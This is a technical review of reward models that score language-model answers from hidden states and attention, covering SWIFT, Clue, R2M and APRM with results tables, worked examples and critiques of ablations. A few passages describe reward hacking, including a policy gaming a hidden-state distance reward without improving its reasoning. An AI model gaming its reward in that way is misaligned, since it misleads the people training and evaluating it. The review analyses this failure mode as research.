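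Several of the other examples follow the same pattern, with large values on the final answer and the end marker. This makes sense because the scorer learned only from whether complete answers were correct, and the hidden state at the end marker can draw on the whole solution. So although SWIFT produces a reward for every token, these rewards are a poor guide to where the reasoning went wrong. Using them as process rewards would mostly reward and penalise the last few tokens.

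Guo and colleagues also tried two ways of combining SWIFT with a text reward model. One was to put the two scores on the same scale and average them. The other was to rank the answers by each score, take the worse of each answer's two ranks, and pick the answer for which that rank was best. Both methods helped on GSM8K and AQuA but hardly at all on MATH, where SWIFT alone was already well ahead.

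There is less evidence on transfer. The released code, which aster2024 maintains as *SWIFT*, comes with a scorer trained on 10,000 samples from DeepScaleR, another mathematics collection, for use on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA. In their slides, Guo, Wu and colleagues call the transfer between datasets strong and say the method also works for helpfulness and safety, but they give no figures for either. Each language model needs its own scorer, which is a minor inconvenience in best-of-N, where the model never changes. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the policy slightly, so a scorer trained on the original model may eventually no longer fit.

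### Comparing an answer with past successes and failures

SWIFT needs very little training, and *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Clue, that has no weights to fit. Clue compares the hidden states of a new answer with average hidden states from earlier answers, which must be labeled as correct or incorrect.

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. Clue takes the hidden states of all layers at both markers and subtracts one set from the other:

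$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

The state at the opening marker depends only on the prompt, so the subtraction is meant to leave the change that the reasoning produced. Clue then averages Δh over past correct answers to get a success centroid, V_succ, and over past incorrect answers to get a failure centroid, V_fail. For a new answer, it measures the distance to each centroid layer by layer and averages over the L layers:

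$$d(\Delta h, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert \Delta h_l - V_l\rVert_2$$

Clue classifies the answer as correct if the success centroid is closer. With a single layer, this would be the same as a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two centroids. To rank several answers to one problem, Clue uses only their distance to the success centroid, with the closest answer ranked first.

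In the first version of *CLUE* (2025), the researchers sampled 32 answers from each language model for every problem in the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023 and for the harder problems in MATH. A program checked the answers, and the researchers computed the centroids from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect ones. They then tested the method on 64 new answers to each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. For comparison, GPT-4o judged the same answers, given either the full reasoning or only the text after it.

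| Verifier | Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 80.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, without the reasoning | 58.6% | 59.2% | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o, with the reasoning | 47.5% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 59.3% |

Clue's results are impressive for Nemotron-1.5B, the weaker of the two models, but much less so for Polaris-4B. The error rates that Liang and colleagues report imply that about 78% of Polaris-4B's answers to AIME 2024 were correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been almost as accurate as Clue. Clue accepted 89.5% of the correct answers there but rejected only 51.3% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o rejected 63.1% of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning. GPT-4o is a weak judge of competition mathematics by current standards, and it did worse when it saw the reasoning,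 so beating it is not strong evidence that hidden states contain something a good reader of the text would miss.

These figures also mix answers to different problems, so Clue could gain a lot by telling easy problems from hard ones. Ranking answers to the same problem avoids this. Liang and colleagues' main example is a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. A majority vote among all 64 answers to each problem solved 17 of the 30 problems (56.7%), and a vote among the 16 answers closest to the success centroid solved 21 (70.0%). The published version adds a test on problems from several domains, and reports that the gains are largest for small models and for models whose confidence poorly predicts correctness.

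If two averages are enough to separate many correct answers from incorrect ones, the hidden states behind them must differ quite consistently. As a reward, though, the distance to a fixed point would have an obvious weakness, because the policy could reduce it by making its hidden states look more like an average success, whether or not its reasoning improved. Liang and colleagues kept their language models frozen throughout, so their results, like SWIFT's, are about choosing answers.

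### R2M: a reward model that follows the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used hidden states in a reward and trained a policy on it. Their method, R2M, is for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where no program can check the answer. In that setting, a text reward model, itself a large language model, learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Such models are prone to reward hacking, often because they give higher scores to long answers or certain formatting, and they go out of date as the policy changes.

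R2M gives the reward model the policy's current hidden states so that it can keep up with changes in the policy. Huang and colleagues chose hidden states after comparing them for pairs of answers and finding that they were more alike when both answers had the same preference label, especially in the deeper layers.

An ordinary reward model of this type reads the prompt and the answer, summarises them in one vector H, and passes H to a small scoring head that outputs a number. R2M adds a second vector. It takes the policy's last-layer hidden states for the same text, one per token, and uses cross-attention to extract what is relevant to H. Cross-attention works like the attention inside a language model, except that the query comes from one network and the information from another. In the formula, q comes from H, while the keys K and values V come from the policy's hidden states:

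$$\hat H = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_o$$

The softmax produces one attention weight per token. Ĥ is the weighted sum of the values, which the matrix W_o converts to the same size as H. The constant d is the width of the attention module, which is 2,048 in the experiments.

At first the cross-attention has not learned anything useful, so R2M starts with the original vector and brings in the new one gradually. At step t of T, the scoring head receives

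$$H_{\text{fin}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T} + \tfrac{1}{2},\; \Omega\right)$$

The weight on the original vector is 1 at the start, 0.85 after a quarter of training and 0.5 halfway through. After three quarters it would be 0.15, but it never falls below the minimum Ω.

The reward model also learns during the run. After each policy update, R2M takes the answers to a prompt, picks the ones with the highest and lowest rewards, and treats them as if a person had preferred the first to the second. The main part of the loss is the usual one for preference pairs:

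$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})$$

With rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.20, and it falls as the gap between them grows. Training updates only the cross-attention and the scoring head, and the large language model inside the reward model stays frozen. This keeps the extra computation low, since the policy already computes the hidden states during its own update.

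A second term is meant to keep the rewards within a group from becoming too similar. R2M standardises the rewards, as GRPO does, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and penalises high entropy. In the experiments this term has a weight of 0.3 and the preference loss 0.7. The entropy is lower when one answer's reward is well above the others. Four answers with standardised rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −1 have an entropy of 1.06, while four with +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 have 0.79. Huang and colleagues say that the term enlarges the gaps between rewards, which is not quite right, because standardising removes the scale and making every gap ten times larger leaves the term unchanged.

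The reward model is trained on its own selection of the best answer, with no new human judgements, so training could in principle reinforce its mistakes. Instead, its accuracy improved on held-out preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The original reward model scored the preferred answer higher 72.3% of the time. Adding the untrained cross-attention reduced this to 68.3% in the run with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and 69.2% in the run with Llama-3-8B. Training then raised it to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively.

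The policies improved as well. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often an answer beats one from a reference model. A length-controlled version of the win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group:

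| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Original, frozen | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Original, with extra training on preference pairs | 30.5% | 32.2% |
| Original, updating only the scoring head | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 27.4% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% | 26.4% |

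With Qwen2.5-3B, R2M raised the length-controlled rate from 21.9% to 24.8%. In summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The gains with GRPO were similar.

R2M therefore offers some evidence for the second claim, that a score based on hidden states can be a good training target. The win rates come from a judge outside the training loop. This makes them more convincing than the higher rewards Huang and colleagues also report, because a reward model that changes during training can give higher rewards without the answers getting better. The policy trained with R2M moved further from its starting point than the one trained with the frozen reward model. Its answers to the AlpacaEval questions were shorter, with an average length of 2,011 against 2,186, so it did not win by writing more.

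But this reward relies heavily on a full-sized text reward model as well as on hidden states. The answers are also short, at most 512 tokens for dialogue and 50 for summaries. Neither task has a verifier, so hidden states have more room to help than in mathematics, where a program already supplies a reliable reward.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on taking the hidden states from the current policy. In their conference poster, Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to trained feedback from the policy, as opposed to frozen feedback or updates to the scoring head alone. The version with noise shows that the content of the hidden states matters, but noise makes the reward worse as it is given more weight, so this version would have done badly even if the hidden states added nothing to the text. Updating only the scoring head is not an equal comparison, because R2M also trains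 an attention module. A fairer control would update that module in the same way but give it the reward model's own hidden states for the same answer, or those of a frozen copy of the policy. If R2M still did better, the advantage would have to come from following the policy as it changes.

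## A reward model that also reads attention: how APRM is built and trained

SWIFT, Clue and R2M score an answer without using the policy's attention maps. A hidden state contains information from earlier tokens but no explicit record of which tokens that information came from. APRM, Han and colleagues' reward model, receives both hidden states and attention. It condenses an answer of any length into 64 vectors and a table of links between them, then computes one score from these.

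### From activations to a score

Take a rollout of 1,000 tokens from Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two policies in the main experiments. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, the model has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, and its hidden states are 2,048 numbers long. APRM turns the activations into a score through these objects:

| Object | Symbol | Size for 1,000 tokens |
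|---|---|---|
| Final-layer hidden states | H | 1,000 × 2,048 |
| Averaged attention map | A | 1,000 × 1,000 |
| Attention-weighted context | AH | 1,000 × 2,048 |
| Fused token states | Z | 1,000 × 2,048 |
| Concept weights | W | 64 × 1,000 |
| Concept states | C | 64 × 2,048 |
| Concept graph | Â_c | 64 × 64, with 16 links per row |
| States in the graph layers | x | 64 × 1,024 |
| Score | s | 1 |

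The first step averages the attention maps over all N_h heads and the last K of the L layers:

$$A = \frac{1}{K N_h}\sum_{\ell > L-K}\;\sum_{h} A^{(\ell,h)}$$

Each row of A still sums to 1, but the average hides what individual heads do. If one of 16 heads puts a weight of 0.8 on a token and the others put none, the layer's average is 0.05. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) describes CHARM, an earlier detector of wrong or unsupported answers that avoids this loss. CHARM also combines attention with hidden states, but it keeps a separate weight for every head and layer on each link between two tokens. To save memory, it discards links on which every weight is small.

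Averaging saves much more memory. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the maps of a single 32-head layer at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens. One averaged map of that length takes about 32 megabytes at two bytes per entry. The software must still compute the weights before it can average them. Han and colleagues train with verl, an open-source reinforcement learning framework that uses flash attention by default. verl's *Attention Implementation Override* (2025) describes how to switch to a standard implementation, which, unlike flash attention, produces the maps.

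APRM then combines each token's hidden state with its context:

$$Z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(H + \mathrm{MLP}(H;\, AH)\big)$$

Row t of AH is the average of the final hidden states of the tokens that token t attended to, weighted by how much t attended to each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that receives this average and the token's own hidden state side by side. APRM adds the MLP's output to the hidden state, and LayerNorm brings the sum to a standard scale.

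### Pooling tokens into concepts

The fused states still form a table with one row per token. APRM reduces it to 64 rows, which Han and colleagues call latent reasoning concepts. Each concept is a learned way of weighting the tokens in an answer. Nobody assigns it a meaning, and it need not match a concept that a person would recognise. A learned matrix W_c, of size 2,048 × 64, gives every token a number for every concept, and a softmax over the tokens turns these numbers into weights:

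$$W = \mathrm{softmax}_T\big((Z W_c)^\top\big), \qquad C = WZ$$

The same weights convert token-to-token attention into links between concepts:

$$\hat A_c = \mathrm{TopKNorm}\big(W A W^\top\big)$$

TopKNorm keeps the 16 largest entries in each row, sets the other 48 to zero and rescales the row to sum to 1.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for three tokens and two concepts. Suppose each fused state has two numbers, and W_c uses the first for concept 1 and the second for concept 2.

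| Token | Fused state | Weight in concept 1 | Weight in concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.08, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0, 0.69) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 1.95) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

For concept 1, the softmax takes the exponentials of 2.08, 0 and 0, which are about 8, 1 and 1, and divides each by their sum of 10. For concept 2, the exponentials are about 1, 2 and 7. Each concept state is the weighted sum of the fused states:

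$$C_1 = 0.8\,(2.08, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 0.69) + 0.1\,(0, 1.95) = (1.66,\ 0.26)$$

$$C_2 = 0.1\,(2.08, 0) + 0.2\,(0, 0.69) + 0.7\,(0, 1.95) = (0.21,\ 1.50)$$

For the links, take the three-token attention map from the first section, in which token 3 puts half of its attention on token 1:

$$WA = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.5&0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.88&0.08&0.04\\0.51&0.21&0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

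$$WAW^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.88&0.08&0.04\\0.51&0.21&0.28\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.2\\0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.716&0.132\\0.457&0.289\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing each row by its sum gives concept 1 a link of 0.84 to itself and 0.16 to concept 2, and concept 2 a link of 0.61 to concept 1 and 0.39 to itself. Concept 2 consists mostly of token 3 and concept 1 mostly of token 1, so the strong link from concept 2 to concept 1 reflects token 3's attention to token 1. Concept 1 has a weak link to concept 2, even though token 1 cannot attend to token 3, because both concepts contain a little of every token. The concept graph therefore no longer strictly follows the order in which the policy wrote the answer.

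The two products come from DiffPool, which Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018) developed in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* to classify graphs such as proteins and social networks. DiffPool uses its softmax to divide each node's membership among the clusters, so every node is fully assigned and a cluster's total grows with the number of nodes in it. APRM instead uses the softmax to divide each concept's weight among the tokens, so a token can count in many concepts or hardly at all. Because each concept state is then a weighted average over the tokens, a longer answer doesn't automatically produce larger values.

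Ying and colleagues also found it hard to train the pooling from the classification signal alone. They added one loss that groups connected nodes and another that pushes each node towards a single cluster. APRM's training uses neither loss, so its concepts can overlap or duplicate each other.

### The graph layers

The 64 concepts now form a graph, with the entries of Â_c as the strengths of the links. APRM shortens each concept state to 1,024 numbers and passes the graph through eight layers of a graph attention network. In each layer, every concept receives information from the others and updates its own state. The calculation resembles attention between tokens, with a query q, a key k and a value v for each concept, but the link e_ij between concepts i and j affects it twice:

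$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + b_{ij}\right), \qquad b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(w_b\, e_{ij} + c_b)$$

$$m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \alpha_{ij}\, g_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad g_{ij} = \sigma(w_g\, e_{ij} + c_g)$$

The bias b_ij changes how concept i divides its attention. The gate g_ij, a number between 0 and 1, then sets how much of the message gets through. Each layer has eight heads, each with its own w_b, c_b, w_g and c_g. The length of a head's queries and keys is d_h.

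Suppose that in the worked example the queries and keys favour neither concept, and that w_b = 2, c_b = −1, w_g = 4 and c_g = −2. For concept 2, the links of 0.61 and 0.39 give biases of +0.11 and −0.11, which split its attention 0.55 to 0.45. Multiplying these by the gates, 0.61 and 0.39, gives the message from concept 1 a weight of 0.34, about twice the 0.17 for concept 2's message to itself.

The bias lies between −0.5 and +0.5, so it can favour one link over another by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Most of the control has to come from the gate and from the queries and keys. A link that TopKNorm has set to zero may still contribute, because the sum runs over all 64 concepts and a zero link still has a gate of σ(c_g), which is 0.12 in this example. Unless the code blocks such links separately, the policy's attention influences the exchange between concepts but doesn't strictly determine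 it.

After the eighth layer, APRM takes the average and the maximum of each vector component across the 64 concepts, joins the two vectors and passes them through another small network, which outputs the score. The eight graph layers each contain four 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and together account for roughly 34 million of the model's 46 million parameters.

### Training on correct and incorrect answers

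Han and colleagues train a first version of APRM before reinforcement learning begins. They use 10,000 mathematics questions, of which 7,000 come from DAPO-17k, a set of competition-style problems, and 3,000 from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. The policy answers each question several times, and the verifier labels every rollout 1 or 0. No person or other model grades the steps. Each training example consists of the question, the rollout, its hidden states, its averaged attention map and the label.

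The ranking loss compares a correct rollout, with score s⁺, and an incorrect rollout for the same question, with score s⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.2 - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the correct rollout scores at least 0.2 higher than the incorrect one, a margin that Han and colleagues chose. Because both rollouts answer the same question, APRM cannot lower the loss by recognising hard questions, as some probes in earlier sections may have done. Questions that the policy always or never solves provide no pairs. If the policy has a 25% chance of solving a question, eight rollouts will all fail about 10% of the time, but with a 2% chance they will all fail about 85% of the time, so the hardest questions contribute little to training.

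The counterfactual loss is meant to make APRM use the attention map. It takes a correct rollout and damages its map by dropping tokens, changing their order or adding random noise. The hidden states stay the same. APRM should then score the original map A above the damaged map Ã:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.2 - [\,s(H, A) - s(H, \tilde A)\,]\big)$$

The total loss gives the ranking loss a weight of 1.0 and the counterfactual loss a weight of 0.05. Suppose a correct rollout scores 0.50, an incorrect one 0.40, and the correct one with a damaged map 0.35:

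$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = 0.2 - 0.10 = 0.10, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = 0.2 - 0.15 = 0.05$$

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.1025$$

The counterfactual part contributes only 0.0025. If training raises the first score to 0.70 and leaves the other two unchanged, the gaps become 0.30 and 0.35, and both losses are zero.

Both losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change neither. An APRM score therefore has no fixed zero and, unlike a SWIFT score, does not translate into a probability of being correct. Widening the gap between two scores beyond 0.2 reduces neither loss, whereas the preference loss in R2M keeps falling as the gap grows.

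An earlier form of the counterfactual loss comes from image recognition. In *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell apart similar birds, cars and aircraft. They replaced its attention maps with random, uniform or reversed ones, left the image features unchanged, and trained the network so that the resulting difference in prediction helped classify the image. Accuracy rose by 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points on the three datasets.

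But Rao and colleagues were training the attention, so their loss could teach the network to attend to better parts of the image. APRM's attention comes from the policy, which doesn't change at this stage, so the loss can only make the scorer more sensitive to the map. A scorer could satisfy the loss by learning to recognise a scrambled or noisy map, which is much easier than recognising a pattern of attention that goes with good reasoning. That wouldn't help it tell correct rollouts from incorrect ones, because both have undamaged maps. Training therefore directly gives APRM some sensitivity to damaged attention, including in the test where Han and colleagues shuffle the attention of a finished APRM.

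The loss does appear to help with ranking, despite its small weight. Without it, ranking accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B falls from 78.55% to 76.43%.

### Ranking accuracy

Han and colleagues report four ranking accuracies for APRM before reinforcement learning. The code version was trained on 3,000 programming problems from the DeepCoder collection.

| Policy | Task | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics | 78.55% |
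| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 85.33% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Mathematics | 91.93% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Code | 75.56% |

All four are well above chance. At 78.55%, APRM misorders about one pair in five, and at 91.93% about one in twelve. The differences between policies are weak evidence about which activations are more informative, because each APRM ranks its own policy's answers. Different policies solve different questions and make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to detect. For example, an answer that breaks off or repeats itself is easier to identify as wrong than one with a single false step.

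APRM can separate many correct answers from incorrect ones, but Han and colleagues do not report how a text reward model ranks the same pairs, so it is unclear whether APRM does better. Guo and colleagues did make that comparison for SWIFT, using a text reward model fine-tuned on the same rollouts.

### What attention and the graph layers add

The most useful ablations compare three scorers for Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the same data with almost the same number of parameters. The first is the full APRM. The second keeps the attention-based pooling into concepts but removes the exchange of information between them. The third is an MLP that receives only hidden states.

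| Scorer | Parameters | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 44.251 million | 91.93% | 75.56% |
| No exchange between concepts | 44.251 million | 90.95% | 75.31% |
| Hidden states only | 44.128 million | 84.39% | 71.42% |

Attention-based pooling accounts for most of the improvement. It adds 6.56 points in mathematics and 3.89 in code over the scorer that uses only hidden states. The exchange between concepts adds another 0.98 points in mathematics and 0.25 in code. With 1,000 independent test pairs, the sampling error of the code figure alone would be about 1.4 points, so the 0.25-point gain in code could easily be chance.

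The scorer that reads only hidden states also lacks the 64 concepts, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of attention. Learned pooling can help without attention maps, as SWIFT's gate did. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping APRM's pooling and replacing the attention map with a uniform one, which carries no information about the policy. Any advantage the full model had over this version would come from the attention map.

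Qwen3.5-2B is also an unusual choice for this test. According to Qwen, only six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention, with eight heads each. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of a weight for each one. These layers have no ordinary attention maps, so APRM can average at most 48 maps, compared with 448 in Qwen3-1.7B. A gain of more than six points from so few maps is encouraging. But the result may not carry over to models where every layer has maps, and Han and colleagues do not report the same three-way comparison for either Qwen3 policy.

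For Qwen3-1.7B, they varied the size of APRM instead:

| Number of concepts | Ranking accuracy | Graph layers | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.68% | 4 | 72.31% |
| 32 | 73.38% | 6 | 72.59% |
| 64 | 78.55% | 8 | 78.55% |
| 128 | 72.82% | 12 | 73.17% |

The six alternatives score within about one point of each other, and the chosen configuration scores more than five points higher. Han and colleagues suggest that too few concepts cannot represent the reasoning, that too many add noise, and that very deep graph networks make the concepts too similar to each other. These explanations would fit a gradual rise and fall in scores better than a jump at one configuration. The jump could come from a lucky training run or more careful tuning of the final version. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help to settle this.

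The depth results are also hard to reconcile with the three-way comparison. On Qwen3.5-2B, removing all exchange between concepts lowers the mathematics score by less than one point, while on Qwen3-1.7B, going from eight graph layers to six lowers the score by six points. This may be partly because the version without exchange has exactly as many parameters as the full model. It probably applies the same matrices to each concept separately, so it loses the exchange but keeps the additional processing. On this evidence, the links between concepts matter little, but it is less clear whether APRM needs the 34 million parameters in its graph layers.

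Other research supports a modest benefit from combining attention with hidden states. Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on a set of mathematics answers and measured AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. The best probe on hidden states scored 78.1, CHARM with attention alone scored 76.5, and CHARM with both scored 81.7. CHARM scored 80.6 without the graph connections, so the graph added about one point, as in APRM.

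The graph helped more when CHARM had to find words in a news summary that the source article did not support, raising the AUROC from 70.8 to 75.4. Adding hidden states made the result worse. The larger gain from the graph makes sense because whether a statement is supported depends partly on where its information came from, and attention maps bear directly on that. An error in a calculation may not show up in attention maps.

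Volodichev and colleagues also tested whether the context supports an answer, using four sizes of Qwen3 on three benchmarks. Adding a few attention statistics to detectors that already used hidden states significantly improved detection in six of the 12 combinations of model size and benchmark, and never made it significantly worse. The detectors read answers written by other models, so the attention maps helped even though they did not come from the model that wrote the text.

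### One score for the whole answer

APRM gives one score to a complete rollout and learns only from whether the final answer was correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) and *VeriGate* (2026) both use "process reward model" for a model that judges each step, so in their terms APRM is closer to an outcome reward model that uses internal activations. It is a process reward model only in the sense that Han and colleagues intend the score to reflect the quality of the reasoning.

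Labels based on final answers can still be used to derive scores for individual steps. *SPRM* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The simpler one, outcome broadcasting, copies the final label to every step, so a harmless step in a failed solution gets the same label as the mistake. The paper's proposed method estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome. APRM could also score an unfinished answer, since the activations up to any point do not depend on later tokens. The change in its score from one step to the next would then give a score for the step. But Han and colleagues train APRM on complete rollouts, so its scores for unfinished answers could be unreliable.

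A more basic limitation is that the labels depend only on the final answer. Suppose the policy guesses a formula in one rollout and happens to get the right number, while in another it reasons correctly until it miscopies a digit in the last line. The verifier labels the first rollout 1 and the second 0, and the ranking loss trains APRM to score the guess at least 0.2 higher. APRM can still learn something about reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than guessing does, and over thousands of pairs this may outweigh such cases. But training equally favors any other feature that distinguishes correct answers, such as a familiar solution method or signs in the last hidden states that the policy is confident of its result.

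## What the APRM score responds to

Han and colleagues tested whether APRM's score reflects sound reasoning or only other features of correct answers. They scrambled the attention maps and compared the scores with another language model's ratings of the written reasoning.

### The shuffle test

In the first test, the researchers randomly shuffled each rollout's attention, left its hidden states unchanged, and measured a trained APRM's ranking accuracy again. They repeated the test on a version trained without the counterfactual loss, which teaches APRM to give lower scores to disturbed attention maps.

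| APRM for | Accuracy, original attention | Accuracy, shuffled attention | Score, original | Score, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.55% | 62.54% | 0.50 | −0.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no counterfactual loss | 76.43% | 76.16% | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.33% | 75.72% | −0.21 | −1.02 |

The two full models lost 16 and 9.6 points after shuffling. Han and colleagues conclude that APRM uses the structure of attention to rank rollouts and doesn't rely solely on hidden states. This is true of the full models, but the version trained without the counterfactual loss lost only 0.27 points. That version received the same attention maps in training, but with only the ranking task to learn from, it made almost no use of which tokens attended to which.

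That version also ranked 76.16% of pairs correctly with scrambled attention, so hidden states allow higher accuracy than the 62.54% in the first row. That lower figure comes from a scorer given maps of a kind it was trained to penalise. A penalty changes the ranking only if it differs between rollouts. Suppose a correct rollout scores 0.5 and an incorrect one 0.3. If shuffling lowers both by 0.4, the correct one still leads, by 0.1 to −0.1. If it lowers the first by 1.6 and the second by 1.3, they end at −1.1 and −1.0, and the order is reversed. The scores in the table fit this account. Shuffling lowered the full model's score by 1.46, and variation in a penalty that large can easily outweigh the small differences between rollouts.

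APRM therefore depends on attention mainly because its training penalised disturbed attention. The benefit to ranking was about two points, and even that gain is uncertain without repeated runs, given how much accuracy varied with the number of concepts and graph layers. Removing the counterfactual loss was also tested only on the smaller policy.

The result makes it harder to credit attention for the 6.56-point gap on Qwen3.5-2B between the pooled scorer and the one that used only hidden states. But if the shuffle only moves attention weights to different tokens, it preserves their values, so a scorer could still use how concentrated the attention was.

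### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have used this kind of test before, in an argument over whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They held the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny. For one negative film review, it was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the attention from "waste" to "was" also left the prediction practically unchanged.

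Jain and Wallace then compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. The average rank correlation between attention and the gradient measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because each of its hidden states mixes in information from other words, so a high weight on a position is not necessarily a high weight on the word there. The same concern applies to APRM, which combines attention with final-layer hidden states, after every layer has mixed in information from other words.

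Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand reveals little about the weights it would produce. They added that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. Their main contribution was a set of better controls, one of which was to retrain the network with uniform attention. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes. They argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so shuffling attention proves little on the news task.

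Another of their controls is closer to what APRM does. They took the attention weights of a trained recurrent network and gave them to a small second network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, the second network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. One model's attention can help another model make a prediction. But the recurrent network's weights helped partly because the second network had no access to context, whereas APRM receives hidden states that contain a lot of context.

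Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls suggest that retraining the scorer on uniform attention maps is a better test than giving shuffled maps to a finished scorer, because the retrained scorer can adapt to uniform maps, while the finished one was never trained on shuffled maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of their network from different random starting points to see how much attention varied by chance. Similar runs would help settle whether APRM's two-point gain is real.

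### Causal tests of attention heads

Later research mostly turned to removing attention heads and measuring the damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says the dispute ended in a compromise, that attention is a partial but valuable signal if researchers test it by intervention.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in a chain of reasoning. Those sentences often set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed some from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1,920 heads and had it attempt 32 mathematics problems, 16 times each. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers.

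| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing other heads, but the difference was clear only once over a quarter of all the heads were gone. At that point, accuracy had fallen by about 36 points with receiver heads removed and about 27 points with other heads removed.

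Some studies report stronger effects. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five to eight attention heads for each of three logical roles reduced accuracy on synthetic reasoning steps to almost zero. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3, the model family APRM was mostly tested on, removing heads with an identified role did far more damage than removing random ones. In Mistral, however, removing random heads was also very harmful.

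The results of these experiments depend heavily on which heads are used for comparison, and also on how heads are removed. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), removing one head cut accuracy on school mathematics from 68.8% to 1.4%. But the paper also tested three randomly chosen early heads in the same model, and removing one of them cut accuracy by 45 points, so it draws no conclusion. When *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) replaced heads' outputs with an average instead of zero, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether the heads were "reasoning" heads or ordinary ones.

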